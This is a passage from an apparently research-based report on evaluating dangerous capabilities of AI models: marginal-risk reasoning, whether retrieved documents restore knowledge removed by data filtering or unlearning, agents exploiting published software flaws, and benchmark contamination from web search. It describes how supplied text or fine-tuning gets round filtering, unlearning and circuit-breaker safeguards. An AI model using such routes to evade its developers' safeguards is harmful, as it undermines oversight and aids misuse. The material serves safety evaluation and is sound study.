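Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this reasoning into a procedure for assessing open-weight models. Drawing on threat modelling in computer security, they compare the risk from these models with the risk from closed models or older technology, such as web search. The difference, called the marginal risk, can still be large. The last column of the table summarizes one of their examples, the use of AI to find flaws in software.

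| Step | What the analyst does | Example, as of early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Names the misuse, the likely actors and their resources | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to attack |
| 2. Existing risk | Describes the misuse that occurs without open-weight models | Attackers already have automated tools for finding flaws |
| 3. Existing defences | Describes current technical and legal protections | Companies layer their defences and pay people who report flaws |
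| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | Looks for what open-weight models add | No known case of attackers succeeding this way with an open-weight model |
| 5. Ease of defence | Considers how defences could adapt | Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems |
| 6. Uncertainty | States the assumptions behind the assessment | Defenders will keep their access to the best tools and invest in using them |

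They therefore judged the marginal risk to be low. That judgement applies to the open-weight models of early 2024, and an analyst would need to redo at least the fourth step for today's more capable models.

The second step helps explain a disagreement about biology. Researchers who skip it may find that an open-weight model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens and conclude that the model is a threat, without considering that the same information is on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against their framework and found the analysis incomplete in six. They add that these six studies aren't necessarily wrong, but don't show added risk on their own.

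A lack of evidence for marginal risk doesn't show that the risk is low, and the framework gives developers no rule for deciding on a release while the evidence is missing. Kapoor and colleagues accept that the framework is not a complete guide to release decisions, since it doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### Could a person search directly?

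In a footnote to *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues apply the same reasoning to retrieval. They accept that an attacker could bypass their filtering of training data by giving the model a search tool, but add that the model would probably not help the attacker much, because a person could run the same searches without it.

The inference suits their own open-book test. They told another language model to write questions that a non-expert would find trivial when given the relevant abstract. If the questions met that standard, anyone who found the right abstract could answer them, and a model that answered from the abstract would add very little.

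Many tasks are harder than that once the text is in hand. Let *f* be the chance that a person finds the text they need, and *u* the chance that they use it correctly once they have it. Their chance of success is *f* × *u*. If the model changes these chances to *f*′ and *u*′, then

uplift = *f*′*u*′ − *fu*.

A shared search tool is a reason to expect *f*′ to be close to *f*, but not to expect *u*′ to be close to *u*.

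Someone who has inherited a 1950s sewing machine may want to know what type of needle it takes. The manual is online and gives the answer in one line. If 90 of 100 owners find the manual and 98% of those read it correctly, about 88 succeed. A model that used the same manual without misreading it would raise this to 90, so the footnote is right in this case, and the uplift is only 2 owners in 100.

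Now suppose the machine skips stitches on stretch fabric. The manual predates needles made for such fabric, so it doesn't mention them. A forum post recommends a needle, but for a machine that takes a different type. A needle maker's chart lists stretch needles by type without naming the machine. The owner may also have put the needle in back to front, and she can't find that out from a web page.

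Again, 90 of 100 owners find all these pages. If 30% of those can work out the repair alone and 70% can do so with the model's help, successes rise from 27 to 63, an uplift of 36, even though every document is public and the model found nothing the owners hadn't. It helped by rejecting the forum post, matching the manual to the chart, and recognising the reversed needle from the owner's description.

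A model may also help users find information, because the results of a search depend on who is searching. A beginner who doesn't know that needles come in incompatible types won't think to search for the chart, but a model that knows this can write the right query.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI systems can provide this kind of help with weapons, lowering the expertise an attacker needs by combining and interpreting information already on the internet and tailoring advice to a particular purpose. It also reports substantial uncertainty about how much this raises the overall risk. The mechanism is plausible, but we can't estimate the size of its effect from the sewing machine example.

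The stretch-fabric case is consistent with the D minus C view, since comparing D with C would measure the 36 successes. But it refutes the inference, made without testing anyone, that the uplift must be close to zero because the text is public.

### How public is public?

"Publicly available" can describe both a Wikipedia article and a scanned thesis in another language that only a specialist would think to look for. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says an open-weight model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates capabilities that are "already cheap and accessible elsewhere". Being cheap and accessible is a much stricter condition than being somewhere on the web.

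Another example from Kapoor and colleagues supports the stricter condition. People could already use photo-editing software to make sexualised images of others without their consent. Kapoor and colleagues nevertheless judge that open-weight image models added considerable risk, because once someone has adapted a model to depict a particular person, people without editing skills can easily use it. Someone who reasoned that anyone could already make such images would have concluded that the models added no risk.

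Williams and colleagues argue that a dangerous AI model that is already available makes a rival model less important only if attackers know about the first and can easily switch to it. The same conditions apply to documents, since an attacker who has never heard of a paper or can't follow it gains little from being able to download it for free.

The measured gain also depends on the time limit. With 40 hours, people using search alone might solve as many tasks as people who also have a model, but with four hours they might solve only half as many. Testers would then report no uplift under the longer limit and a lot under the shorter one, so they need to justify the limit by how long a real attacker would keep trying.

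### Many small increases

Critics object that each new model can look harmless compared with the last while the total risk keeps growing. Suppose people solve 50 tasks with search alone, and each of five successive models lets them solve 4 more than the one before. No model comes near the uplift threshold of 20 tasks when compared with its predecessor, but the fifth reaches it when compared with search alone.

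*International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and argues that companies or regulators must first set a stable level of tolerable risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with existing ones can be useful, but calls making open-weight releases depend on comparisons with earlier releases a slippery slope.

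A blog post, *marginal risk is bs*, points out that a developer can make its marginal risk look smaller by advancing at the same pace in smaller steps. Increases also add up across companies, so if ten companies each add 1% in a month, total risk rises by about 10%.

A commenter on the post replied that the risks from different developers overlap. In the example given, two developers who might build a catastrophic system create an 86.4% chance of disaster, and a third raises it only to 89.3%. The post's author accepted the correction. But the example doesn't support relying on marginal risk well, because the third developer could justify going ahead by citing the increase of only 2.9 percentage points.

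Supporters of D minus C can fairly reply that this objection applies only to a baseline that moves with each release. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, without modern AI systems, with a "post-AI" one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Search without AI is a pre-AI baseline, so testers who used it would count all 20 tasks against the fifth model.

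Companies have not kept to such a baseline. Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that the safety frameworks of at least six AI companies referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Under Meta's framework, a model was critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. If either of two available models would be enough to cause the catastrophe, neither would count as critical.

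Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who became ill after working in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two would have caused the disease. Each owner could claim that its conduct made no difference, but courts in some places would hold all five liable.

Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss after Wallace and colleagues had compared it with existing models. It objects that the baseline for this approach keeps changing and that the approach had no external oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations.

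A fixed baseline still has some problems. Ten models could each give an uplift of 15, below the threshold, while an attacker who combined their different strengths could gain more than 20. Search engines also now display AI-written answers, so testers have to specify what they mean by ordinary search, or the baseline will drift anyway.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) generally favours marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger. It recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* adds that stronger defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. That answers the objection only if someone checks that the defences are keeping pace with the models.

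### The sceptical case in 2024 and since

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) argued that the biological risk from AI was smaller than public debate suggested. They concluded that the language models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack compared with internet access alone. Of the three studies they reviewed that made this comparison, two found no statistically significant uplift, and the third, by Anthropic, reported a minor uplift.

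They also argue, independently of those studies, that getting information is only an early stage of an attack, and that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. Even a large gain in information might therefore barely change the chance of success. They knew of no study that had connected help with information to the later steps, and they call for research on the whole chain.

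This argument is strongest against models that only pass on text. Peppin and colleagues themselves cite OpenAI's assessment of its 2024 model o1, which found that the model could help experts with operational planning but could not replace the hands-on skills that non-experts lack. A model that helps with planning does more than a search engine, although here the gain went to experts, who needed it least.

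Kapoor and Bommasani also co-wrote the paper, as did Stephen Casper, one of *Deep Ignorance*'s two lead authors. The main statements of this view are therefore less independent of one another than they might appear.

Peppin and colleagues wrote that harm from AI in biology was a future risk rather than an immediate one, but that dismissing it would be irresponsible. Developers began to act on that risk within months. According to O'Brien and colleagues, Anthropic activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training produce weapons. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution.

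The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says AI systems now match or exceed experts on many benchmarks of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* cites an international expert consensus that advances in AI are lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse.

These developments weaken the sceptical case, but none of them measures D minus C. Anthropic and OpenAI acted because they could not exclude a danger, benchmarks usually test a model without a person, and a consensus statement records expert opinion. The studies Peppin and colleagues reviewed did try to measure the gain over the internet, but with models such as GPT-4 that are well out of date. A developer that wants to rely on a small gain over search needs new trials with current models. Without them, it can add safeguards before anyone knows how large the gain is, as Anthropic and OpenAI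 did in 2025.

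## Whether retrieved text can replace knowledge the model lacks

A low closed-book score, from condition A (the test without search), is reassuring only to the extent that the model stays incapable when given the missing text. If documents can supply everything the model lacks, the score is almost no guide to what an attacker with a search tool could do. Researchers can investigate this by giving a model text that contains knowledge it lacks.

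### Training a model without the subject

O'Brien and colleagues ran a direct version of this experiment in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word). They left the text unfiltered for one model, and for the others they first removed documents about dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. They kept the rest of the set-up the same, so any difference in what the models knew should come from the filtering.

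Both filters started with a list of about 6,000 terms that seldom appear outside the subject. They kept every document with fewer than two of these terms, which was roughly nine in ten. The stricter filter removed all the others. The looser one did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but for the last 50 billion it passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which restored the harmless ones.

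O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge by turning 1,076 of the WMDP biology questions into a fill-in test. Software measures the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation of the question. The model is never shown the options together, so it can't do well by comparing them and picking the longest. The filtered models scored about as well as random guessing, while their scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense barely changed.

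Filtering appears to succeed under condition A. A developer who relied on the closed-book score would conclude that these models could give an attacker almost no help with the subject.

### The same subject with the text supplied

O'Brien and colleagues built a second test to check that conclusion. They used another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from 1,000 biology paper abstracts. They then tested every model closed-book and again with the relevant abstract in its input.

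O'Brien and colleagues report that, without the abstract, the filtered model did little better than guessing on this test. Adding that single paragraph brought it close to the unfiltered model, though still slightly below it. They suggest that the best answers may draw on both the passage and knowledge in the weights, which would explain the remaining gap.

O'Brien and colleagues wanted questions that were trivial to answer with the abstract at hand. If an abstract says that a certain beetle lays its eggs on the underside of pear leaves in late May, anyone who can read it can say when the beetle lays its eggs. Planning to protect an orchard from the beetle takes much more, such as knowing which treatments harm the fruit and what to do if spring comes early. The open-book test requires only the equivalent of finding the egg-laying date.

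O'Brien and colleagues also gave each model exactly the right text, with nothing misleading or contradictory beside it, which they describe as perfect retrieval. A real search tool would do worse, so in that respect the result probably overstates what a model of this size could recover.

O'Brien and colleagues tested weak models, so their results may understate how much retrieved text can help. They stopped training once the models could reach 50% on the ordinary WMDP biology questions, and they never trained the models to follow instructions. A more capable model that lacked the same knowledge would probably get more out of a document, especially on a task that takes several steps, but these experiments don't measure how much more.

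Circuit breaking is extra training that scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. Unlike models that had only been filtered, filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering the biology questions correctly even when they were given the answer. Both kinds do badly on a closed-book test, so only the open-book test separates a model that lacks the knowledge from one that also can't use it. Further training combined with the abstract overcame every safeguard in the study, so the distinction is most useful for models whose weights the developer keeps private.

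### Why removing knowledge does not keep it out

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *UnUnlearning* that this would happen. They use "ununlearning" to mean using the model's input to restore knowledge a developer has removed, or to supply knowledge the model never learned. The paper contains no experiments, but the argument is simple enough to follow from one of its examples.

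A model might know that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. If its developer removed the idea of a tiger perfectly, the model would be identical to one that had never read about tigers. It would still know what a cat is, and it would still know what "big" and "striped" mean, because it needs both to recognise zebras. A user could then define a tiger in one sentence, under any name, and the model could reason about tigers again.

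In symbols, let *M* be the original model and *M*′ the model after removal. If *q* is a question about the removed subject and *c* is the text that a user adds, Shumailov and colleagues' claim is that

*M*′(*c* + *q*) ≈ *M*(*q*).

The developer could also remove "big" and "striped", but then the model would get worse at answering questions about zebras. Dangerous subjects overlap with harmless ones in the same way, so a developer can't remove all the parts without harming permitted uses. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that unlearning is not enough on its own and that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs.

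The argument is strongest when the missing idea is a short combination of things the model already knows, and weaker when the parts are missing too or when using the idea takes practice. Shumailov and colleagues note that a description alone is not always enough for a model to do a task perfectly. *Deep Ignorance* removed whole documents on a subject rather than one definition, and the filtered models could still answer single questions from an abstract. Neither paper shows whether a description would be enough for a long piece of work.

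### Having the text and not using it

In ordinary use, a model has to find the right paragraph itself by searching, choosing a page and reading it, and it can fail at each step.

Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, studied such failures with 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended. In one case in August 2026, they asked a model with web search whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The model ran one search, got 18 results and opened none. It answered yes and cited PayPal's website, although Chriss's successor had taken over in March.

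Overall, search still greatly improved accuracy. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, got about 23% of open questions right without search and 93.5% with its built-in search. Six open-weight set-ups, all given the same fixed list of search results, scored between 85.8% and 95.4%. So for simple facts, the model keeps most of the benefit that *Deep Ignorance* found with a supplied abstract, even when it has to find the page itself.

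The models were more reliable when they read the pages. Across the tests with fixed results, answers based only on the short extracts in a results list were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. On 50 claims about sport, one open-weight model, gemma-4-31b, accepted the outdated version 14 times when it had to find the page, but never when Walters and colleagues put the page into its input. The much smaller qwen3-8b improved less, from 16 errors in 49 to 8 in 49, so putting a page in the input doesn't guarantee that a model will use it.

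These models had an old answer stored in their weights that competed with the new one. Walters and colleagues looked inside three of them as they answered questions about footballers who had changed clubs. When qwen3-8b got one wrong, the new club was ahead for part of the computation, but the old club overtook it in the final layers. A model that never learned the subject has no old answer, so it should make fewer mistakes of this kind, though it could still fail by not opening the page.

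Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, separated the effect of having the answer from the effect of having documents on the same subject. They asked five open-weight models 346 hazardous questions, which another model had written from Wikipedia articles, and varied the documents they gave the models. They also tested the models on 1,000 harmless questions from an existing benchmark. The table gives the percentage of accurate answers, rounded to whole numbers.

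| Model | Harmless: no documents | Harmless: answer supplied | Harmless: answer among distractors | Hazardous: no documents | Hazardous: answer supplied | Hazardous: related documents only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 5 | 90 | 30 | 26 | 75 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 88 | 20 | 6 | 41 | 4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 4 | 84 | 28 | 26 | 91 | 19 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10 | 92 | 33 | 10 | 41 | 13 |
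| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 82 | 24 | 16 | 83 | 17 |

Supplying a document that contained the answer raised every model's accuracy by a wide margin, on both hazardous and harmless questions. Related documents without the answer helped far less. Three of the models did worse with them than with no documents, perhaps because they looked for the answer in the text and responded that it wasn't there. Retrieval helps with questions like these by supplying the specific missing fact, and related material doesn't seem to help a model work that fact out.

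Accuracy on the harmless questions fell to between about 20% and 33% when some of the documents were distracting and only a limited amount of text contained the answer. This usefully corrects the open-book result in *Deep Ignorance*, where the models were given only the right text. But all five models are small by current standards, and Walters and colleagues found much higher scores with search, so the size of the drop probably depends heavily on the model, the questions and the documents.

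The hazardous scores also depend on whether a model refuses to answer, not just on its ability. Phi-4 was the best of the five at finding harmless answers in a document, at 92%, yet it answered only 41% of the hazardous questions accurately when it was given the answer. Since it can evidently find answers in text, refusals probably explain much of the shortfall. A low open-book score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability, unless the testers used a version that doesn't refuse.

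### Known software flaws

Answering a question from a document requires little more than reading, but attacking a computer system using a published description of its flaw also requires the model to act on what it reads, often over many steps. Fang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. They gave GPT-4 a set of tools and ran it on 15 real, publicly known software flaws, with and without each flaw's published description.

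GPT-4 succeeded on 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) with the description and 1 of the 15 (7%) without it. The sample is small, so the 95% ranges are wide, at roughly 60% to 98% with the description and 0% to 32% without. The ranges don't overlap, though, so the description clearly made a large difference.

Fang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models the same descriptions they gave GPT-4, and all nine failed on every flaw. A supporter of condition A could still credit the descriptions, since GPT-4 could do almost nothing without them. The descriptions gave GPT-4 knowledge it lacked about each flaw, but it already had the skill to use that knowledge. The other models apparently lacked the skill, and the text did not replace it.

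This also explains how closed-book scores can mislead evaluators about which models are dangerous. Without descriptions, GPT-4 solved one of 15 tasks and another model solved none, a difference that could easily be chance. With descriptions, the difference was 13 tasks. An evaluator who saw only the first comparison would have had no good reason to treat GPT-4 differently from the other models.

A year later, *CVE-Bench* (2025) tested three AI agents on a different set of real flaws, all in web applications. The agents succeeded on up to 13% without a description and up to 25% with one. The flaws and test conditions differed from those in 2024, so these figures don't show that models had become worse, but they do suggest that the 80-point gain Fang and colleagues found was unusually large. Over five attempts, one agent did better without the description, because it looked for other flaws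 and found easier ones than those described.

Both results are now old. OpenAI has since rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity, a level far beyond anything these studies tested. A model that can find flaws on its own has less need of a published description. Retrieval may therefore add little on this kind of task for weak models, which can't use the text, or for very strong ones, which don't need it. The gain would be largest for models in between, like GPT-4 in 2024. If a model's closed-book and open-book scores differ only slightly, an evaluator can't tell whether the model is too weak to use the text or too strong to need it without also looking at how high both scores are.

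### Learning a language from a book

Translation offers a harmless way to study what happens when a model lacks almost all the relevant knowledge. Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua, has hardly any written material for a model to train on, but a linguist has described it in a 500-page grammar. In 2023 Tanzer and colleagues gave language models the grammar and other materials and asked them to translate. The models managed some translation but did worse than a person who didn't speak Kalamang but had studied the same materials.

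In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested which parts of the book had helped. They separated its translated examples, including sentences and word pairs, from its explanations of how the language works. They gave each part to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and scored the translations from 0 to 100 by how closely the characters and words matched a reference translation.

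| Text supplied | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

Most of the improvement came from the examples, although they made up less than a fifth of the book. Adding the explanations did not improve translation into English. The model scored 3.6 points higher on translation into Kalamang with the whole book than with the examples alone, but Aycock and colleagues could account for this difference by counting how many of the words in the test appeared in the supplied text. They found no evidence that the model used the grammatical rules effectively for translation.

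They also trained a small translation model on example sentences from the book, which put the information into its weights instead of its input. It scored 34.2 into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book. Into English it did worse, at 28.6. So for translation into Kalamang, it made little difference whether the system had learned the examples beforehand or looked at them during the test. This makes it harder to justify crediting a model with what it can do from training but not with what it can do by looking things up.

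If models could only imitate examples, retrieval would be of little help in following instructions, because manuals often state a rule without an example that fits the case at hand. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, tested rule-following more cleanly by inventing pairs of artificial languages that no model could have seen in training. Every sentence had a correct translation, so software could check the models' answers exactly.

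Each rule in such a grammar matches a feature of one language with its counterpart in the other. One rule might put the verb before the object in the first language and after it in the second, as when "I open the box" becomes the Japanese equivalent of "I the box open". Other rules pair individual words. To translate a sentence, the model has to look up each word and apply every rule that affects word order or word endings.

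OpenAI's GPT-5 was almost perfect with the smallest grammars and the shortest sentences, so a model can follow supplied rules, although Aycock and colleagues' results might suggest otherwise. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew towards the thousands of rules a human language would need, and noticeably on sentences of more than 20 words. The models Petty and colleagues tested were especially prone to choosing the wrong word from the supplied vocabulary, inventing words, or leaving words untranslated. Many of these errors are failures to find the right entry in a long text, so better retrieval might reduce them by showing the model only the entries it needs.

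Petty and colleagues also found that the usual overlap scores made translations look considerably better than exact checking did. The Kalamang table reports overlap scores, so it is safer for comparing sets of materials than for judging how well Gemini could translate.

Developers can train models to make better use of such materials. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on several little-known languages, rewarding it for good translations. For each sentence, they supplied dictionary entries, a few translated examples and, where available, grammar passages. They then tested the model on five languages that were not part of this training, including Kalamang.

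On those five languages, the average score rose from about 18 to about 27 out of 100. When Šnajdr and colleagues trained the model to copy correct translations instead, its average on the new languages fell to 9, even though it did better on the languages it had trained on. Copying seems to have taught the model particular languages, while the rewards taught it something about using a dictionary and examples. A score of 27 is still low, but the comparison shows that when two models have the same documents and a similar lack of knowledge about a subject, one can score three times as high by making better use of the text.

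A model may do badly on an open-book test because nobody has trained it to use the documents. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss comparable training when they taught it to use a browser.

### From single facts to long procedures

The evidence against relying on condition A is strong for single facts. Filtered models recovered most of their lost performance when given an abstract, and models with live search answered most questions about events after their training. A near-chance closed-book score on a factual test should barely lower anyone's estimate of what the model can answer with a search tool, provided the fact is online and reasonably easy to find.

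Retrieval only partly replaces missing knowledge of procedures, and how much it replaces depends on the model and the length of the task. GPT-4 could act on a description that was useless to GPT-3.5, and GPT-5 could apply a short grammar but made more and more mistakes with a long one. A closed-book score is a poor guide here too, because it doesn't measure how well a model uses instructions. But a developer can't assume that a model with a manual is as capable as one that learned the subject in training.

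Small differences on single facts can also grow over a long task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unfiltered model uses each supplied fact correctly 95% of the time and a filtered model 93% of the time. If a task has 20 steps, each step depends on one fact and nobody corrects mistakes, the unfiltered model completes about 36% of its attempts (0.95<sup>20</sup>) and the filtered model about 23% (0.93<sup>20</sup>). The slight shortfall that O'Brien and colleagues found with the abstract could therefore matter more in practice than it appears to, although the gap would be narrower if the model or user caught errors along the way.

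None of these experiments tested whether a model that lacked knowledge of a scientific subject could complete a long task using a large set of documents. They also don't show how far text can make up for practical knowledge that people seldom write down, such as how a mixture should look after a successful step. If no document contains that knowledge, a search tool can't retrieve it, and the model would have to work it out from the knowledge it already has.

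A fair test would give a filtered and an unfiltered model the same documents and the same harmless multi-step task in the filtered subject. O'Brien and colleagues have published both kinds of model, so other researchers could try this now. But both models might fail because they have only 6.9 billion parameters, and a developer would probably need to train a much larger pair to get a convincing answer.

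## What a higher score with web search measures

Scores often rise when testers turn on web search. The model may have found useful material and applied it, or it may have found the answers to the test. Researchers who supply an abstract or a grammar know exactly what the model read. With web search, the model chooses which pages to read, and the web contains solutions to many published benchmarks.

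### Answers, methods and background facts

Suppose a tester gives a model a chess puzzle in which White can force checkmate in four moves. With search on, the model might find the puzzle's published solution, find an article that teaches a general method for attacking a castled king, or check a background fact, such as when a pawn may capture en passant.

Looking up the article, the rule or the published solution could turn a failure into a success. But the tester set the puzzle to learn how the model would do in other positions. The article and the rule would help in many of them, so a success that relied on either still tells the tester something about those positions. The published solution helps only with this puzzle, and a model that copied it could be bad at chess. Copying the solution is plainly contamination, a rise in a test score because the model saw the test's answers, while the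 other two look-ups are not.

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) uses nearly the same distinction. Deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web in many steps and writes reports, ran on an early version of OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI tested it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a deliberately vulnerable system to recover a hidden string, the "flag". OpenAI counts copying the flag from a published solution as contamination, but not reading a write-up of a different challenge. Partial write-ups and a challenge's source code, which a model may come across without looking for a solution, are harder to classify.

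It helps to ask whether someone doing the real task could find a page like the one the model found. Nobody has published a solution for a flaw that nobody has discovered, so a published solution spoils a challenge meant to represent finding such a flaw. Other tests represent attacks on known flaws, like the 15 that Fang and colleagues gave GPT-4. If someone has posted working attack code for a known flaw, an attacker can download it too, so hiding the page from the model makes the test less realistic. Correspondence chess players may consult opening books, so a test of how well a model would play correspondence chess should allow them.

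ProtocolQA tests whether models can find errors inserted into published laboratory protocols. A model that finds the original protocol can spot the error by comparing the two. The original gives away the answer, but checking it is also what a sensible scientist would do after a failed experiment. A high score achieved this way would show that the model can find and compare documents, but not whether it could find a mistake in a protocol that has never been online.

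### The capture-the-flag results

OpenAI used more than 100 public challenges and grouped them by whether they require high school, college or professional skill. The model had a Linux machine with common security tools and made 16 attempts at each challenge. The main measure, pass@12, counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts. OpenAI also reported pass@1, the success rate for a single attempt. The table gives results for the released version of deep research.

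| Level | 12 attempts, no browsing | 12 attempts, browsing | One attempt, browsing | One attempt, browsing, contaminated runs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 82% | 92% | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| College | 55% | 91% | 56.8% | 39% |
| Professional | 47% | 70% | 29.6% | 17.7% |

The first two columns show that the model scored much higher with browsing, by 36 points at college level, but OpenAI concluded that most of the gain came from contamination and that browsing may not have meaningfully improved the model's hacking ability. In many runs, the model had picked up crucial steps or whole flags from write-ups of the same challenge. OpenAI removed those runs and compared single attempts, because some challenges then had fewer than 12 valid attempts. The remaining results were within the margin of error of the results without browsing.

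Counting the best of 12 attempts makes this kind of contamination affect the score much more. If a model has a 10% chance of finding a write-up of the solution in any one attempt, the chance that it finds one at least once in 12 attempts is 1 − 0.9<sup>12</sup>, or about 72%. A developer that reports only pass@12 with live search may mostly be measuring how easy the write-ups are to find.

In the remaining runs, the model could still look up methods and background facts, but these apparently added little, at least for this model on these challenges. Wallace and colleagues later found, similarly, that gpt-oss seldom got useful help from its browser once they had blocked the solutions.

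This finding may not hold for hacking in general. OpenAI had checked that every challenge could be solved without browsing and had downloaded any necessary software in advance. That made the comparison fair, but it excluded tasks that require looking something up, where search should help most. A result within the margin of error is also compatible with a small gain. OpenAI calculated its margins by resampling attempts at a fixed set of challenges, so they don't include the variation that would come from choosing different challenges. It acknowledges that this method can understate the uncertainty when the set is small.

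A contaminated score can still help rule out a danger. No model the company tested reached its High threshold for cybersecurity, even with the contaminated runs counted as successes. Copying had only raised the scores, so correcting for it could not have changed that result. A developer can therefore start with the uncorrected score and look for copying only if the score reaches the threshold. The developer would still have to allow for better tools that might raise the score later.

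### What dropping runs does to a score

Removing contaminated runs can still leave a misleading score, because the runs that remain may not be typical. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a challenge and would solve it in 40 of them without seeing the solution. It searches only when it is stuck, so it never searches in those 40. In the other 60, it finds and copies a published solution 30 times and fails 30 times, for a raw score of 70%. Dropping the copied runs leaves 40 successes in 70 attempts, or 57%, which is well above the 40% it would solve without seeing the solution.

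Now suppose the model searches at the start of every attempt and happens to find the solution in 30 of 100. It succeeds in those 30 and in 28 of the other 70, for a raw score of 58%. Dropping the copied runs leaves 28 out of 70, or exactly 40%. The correction works here because finding the solution was unrelated to whether the model would have succeeded without it.

The correction can also make a score too low. Well-known, easy challenges may attract more write-ups than obscure, hard ones. Dropping the contaminated runs would then remove many in which the model would have succeeded without a write-up, and leave mostly hard challenges.

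Testers can show how much this matters by reporting a range. If *n* is the number of attempts, *d* the number dropped and *s* the number of successes among the rest, the success rate without copying lies between

*s*/*n* and (*s* + *d*)/*n*.

The lower figure counts every dropped run as a failure, and the upper figure counts every one as a success. The usual correction, *s*/(*n* − *d*), assumes the dropped runs would have succeeded at the same rate as the others. In the two invented cases, the ranges are 40% to 70% and 28% to 58%, and each includes the true figure.

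OpenAI's percentages allow a similar rough calculation. If they are averages over all attempts at a level, removing the contaminated runs could lower the college score from 56.8% to 39% only if at least 29% of the attempts were contaminated. The ranges are then at least as wide as 28% to 57% for college, 54% to 63% for high school, and 15% to 30% for professional.

The model scored about the same without browsing as in the cleaned browsing runs, which supports the company's conclusion. The match could also be a coincidence, if useful methods from the web raised the score while dropping many easy runs lowered it. Hiding the solutions and rerunning the test would separate these explanations, because testers would have few or no runs to drop.

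### Smaller gains in biology

Browsing substantially improves biology scores, according to Wallace and colleagues, but the differences that OpenAI reported for deep research are mostly small.

| Test | Without browsing | With browsing | Gain in points | Are the questions public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge and troubleshooting | 68% | 72% | 4 | No |
| WMDP biology | 87% | 90% | 3 | Yes |
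| BioLP-Bench (errors in laboratory protocols) | – | – | 2 | Yes |
| ProtocolQA, rewritten to need short written answers | 27% | 28% | 1 | Yes, in multiple-choice form |

The one-point gain on ProtocolQA is about one question out of 108 and could easily be chance. The three-point gain on WMDP was measured on 1,520 questions and is more likely to be real. It is also larger than it looks, since the model had only 13 points left to gain. But WMDP's questions and answers are public, so some of that gain could come from pages that discuss the benchmark.

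The practical-knowledge test, which the company wrote with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and never published, gives cleaner evidence. Its questions are meant to be hard to answer without having done the work or asking someone who has. Search still raised the score by four points, which suggests that some of this supposedly unwritten knowledge is online, or that the model could work it out from what it found there.

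OpenAI also reports that browsing helped on 350 unpublished questions from SecureBio about troubleshooting virology experiments, though its discussion doesn't say by how much. It attributes the improvement to useful information on the web, since the model had no way to find earlier solutions to those questions. If browsing does substantially improve biology scores, this test may account for much of the improvement. The result is at least enough evidence to reject the idea that every gain from search comes from contamination.

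The company often treats a small gap between the two scores as a sign that contamination had little effect, which is reasonable but not conclusive. Search can also waste a model's time, and deep research did slightly worse with browsing on some programming tasks. A loss of that kind could offset a gain from copying and leave the gap small. The comparison also can't detect answers that the model memorised in training, because those raise both scores.

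A small gap for one model may also not carry over to the next. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published five months later, lowered an earlier ProtocolQA result for o3 with browsing after "further decontamination efforts". The old score of 43% was just above the median expert's 42%, but after the correction every model scored below that expert.

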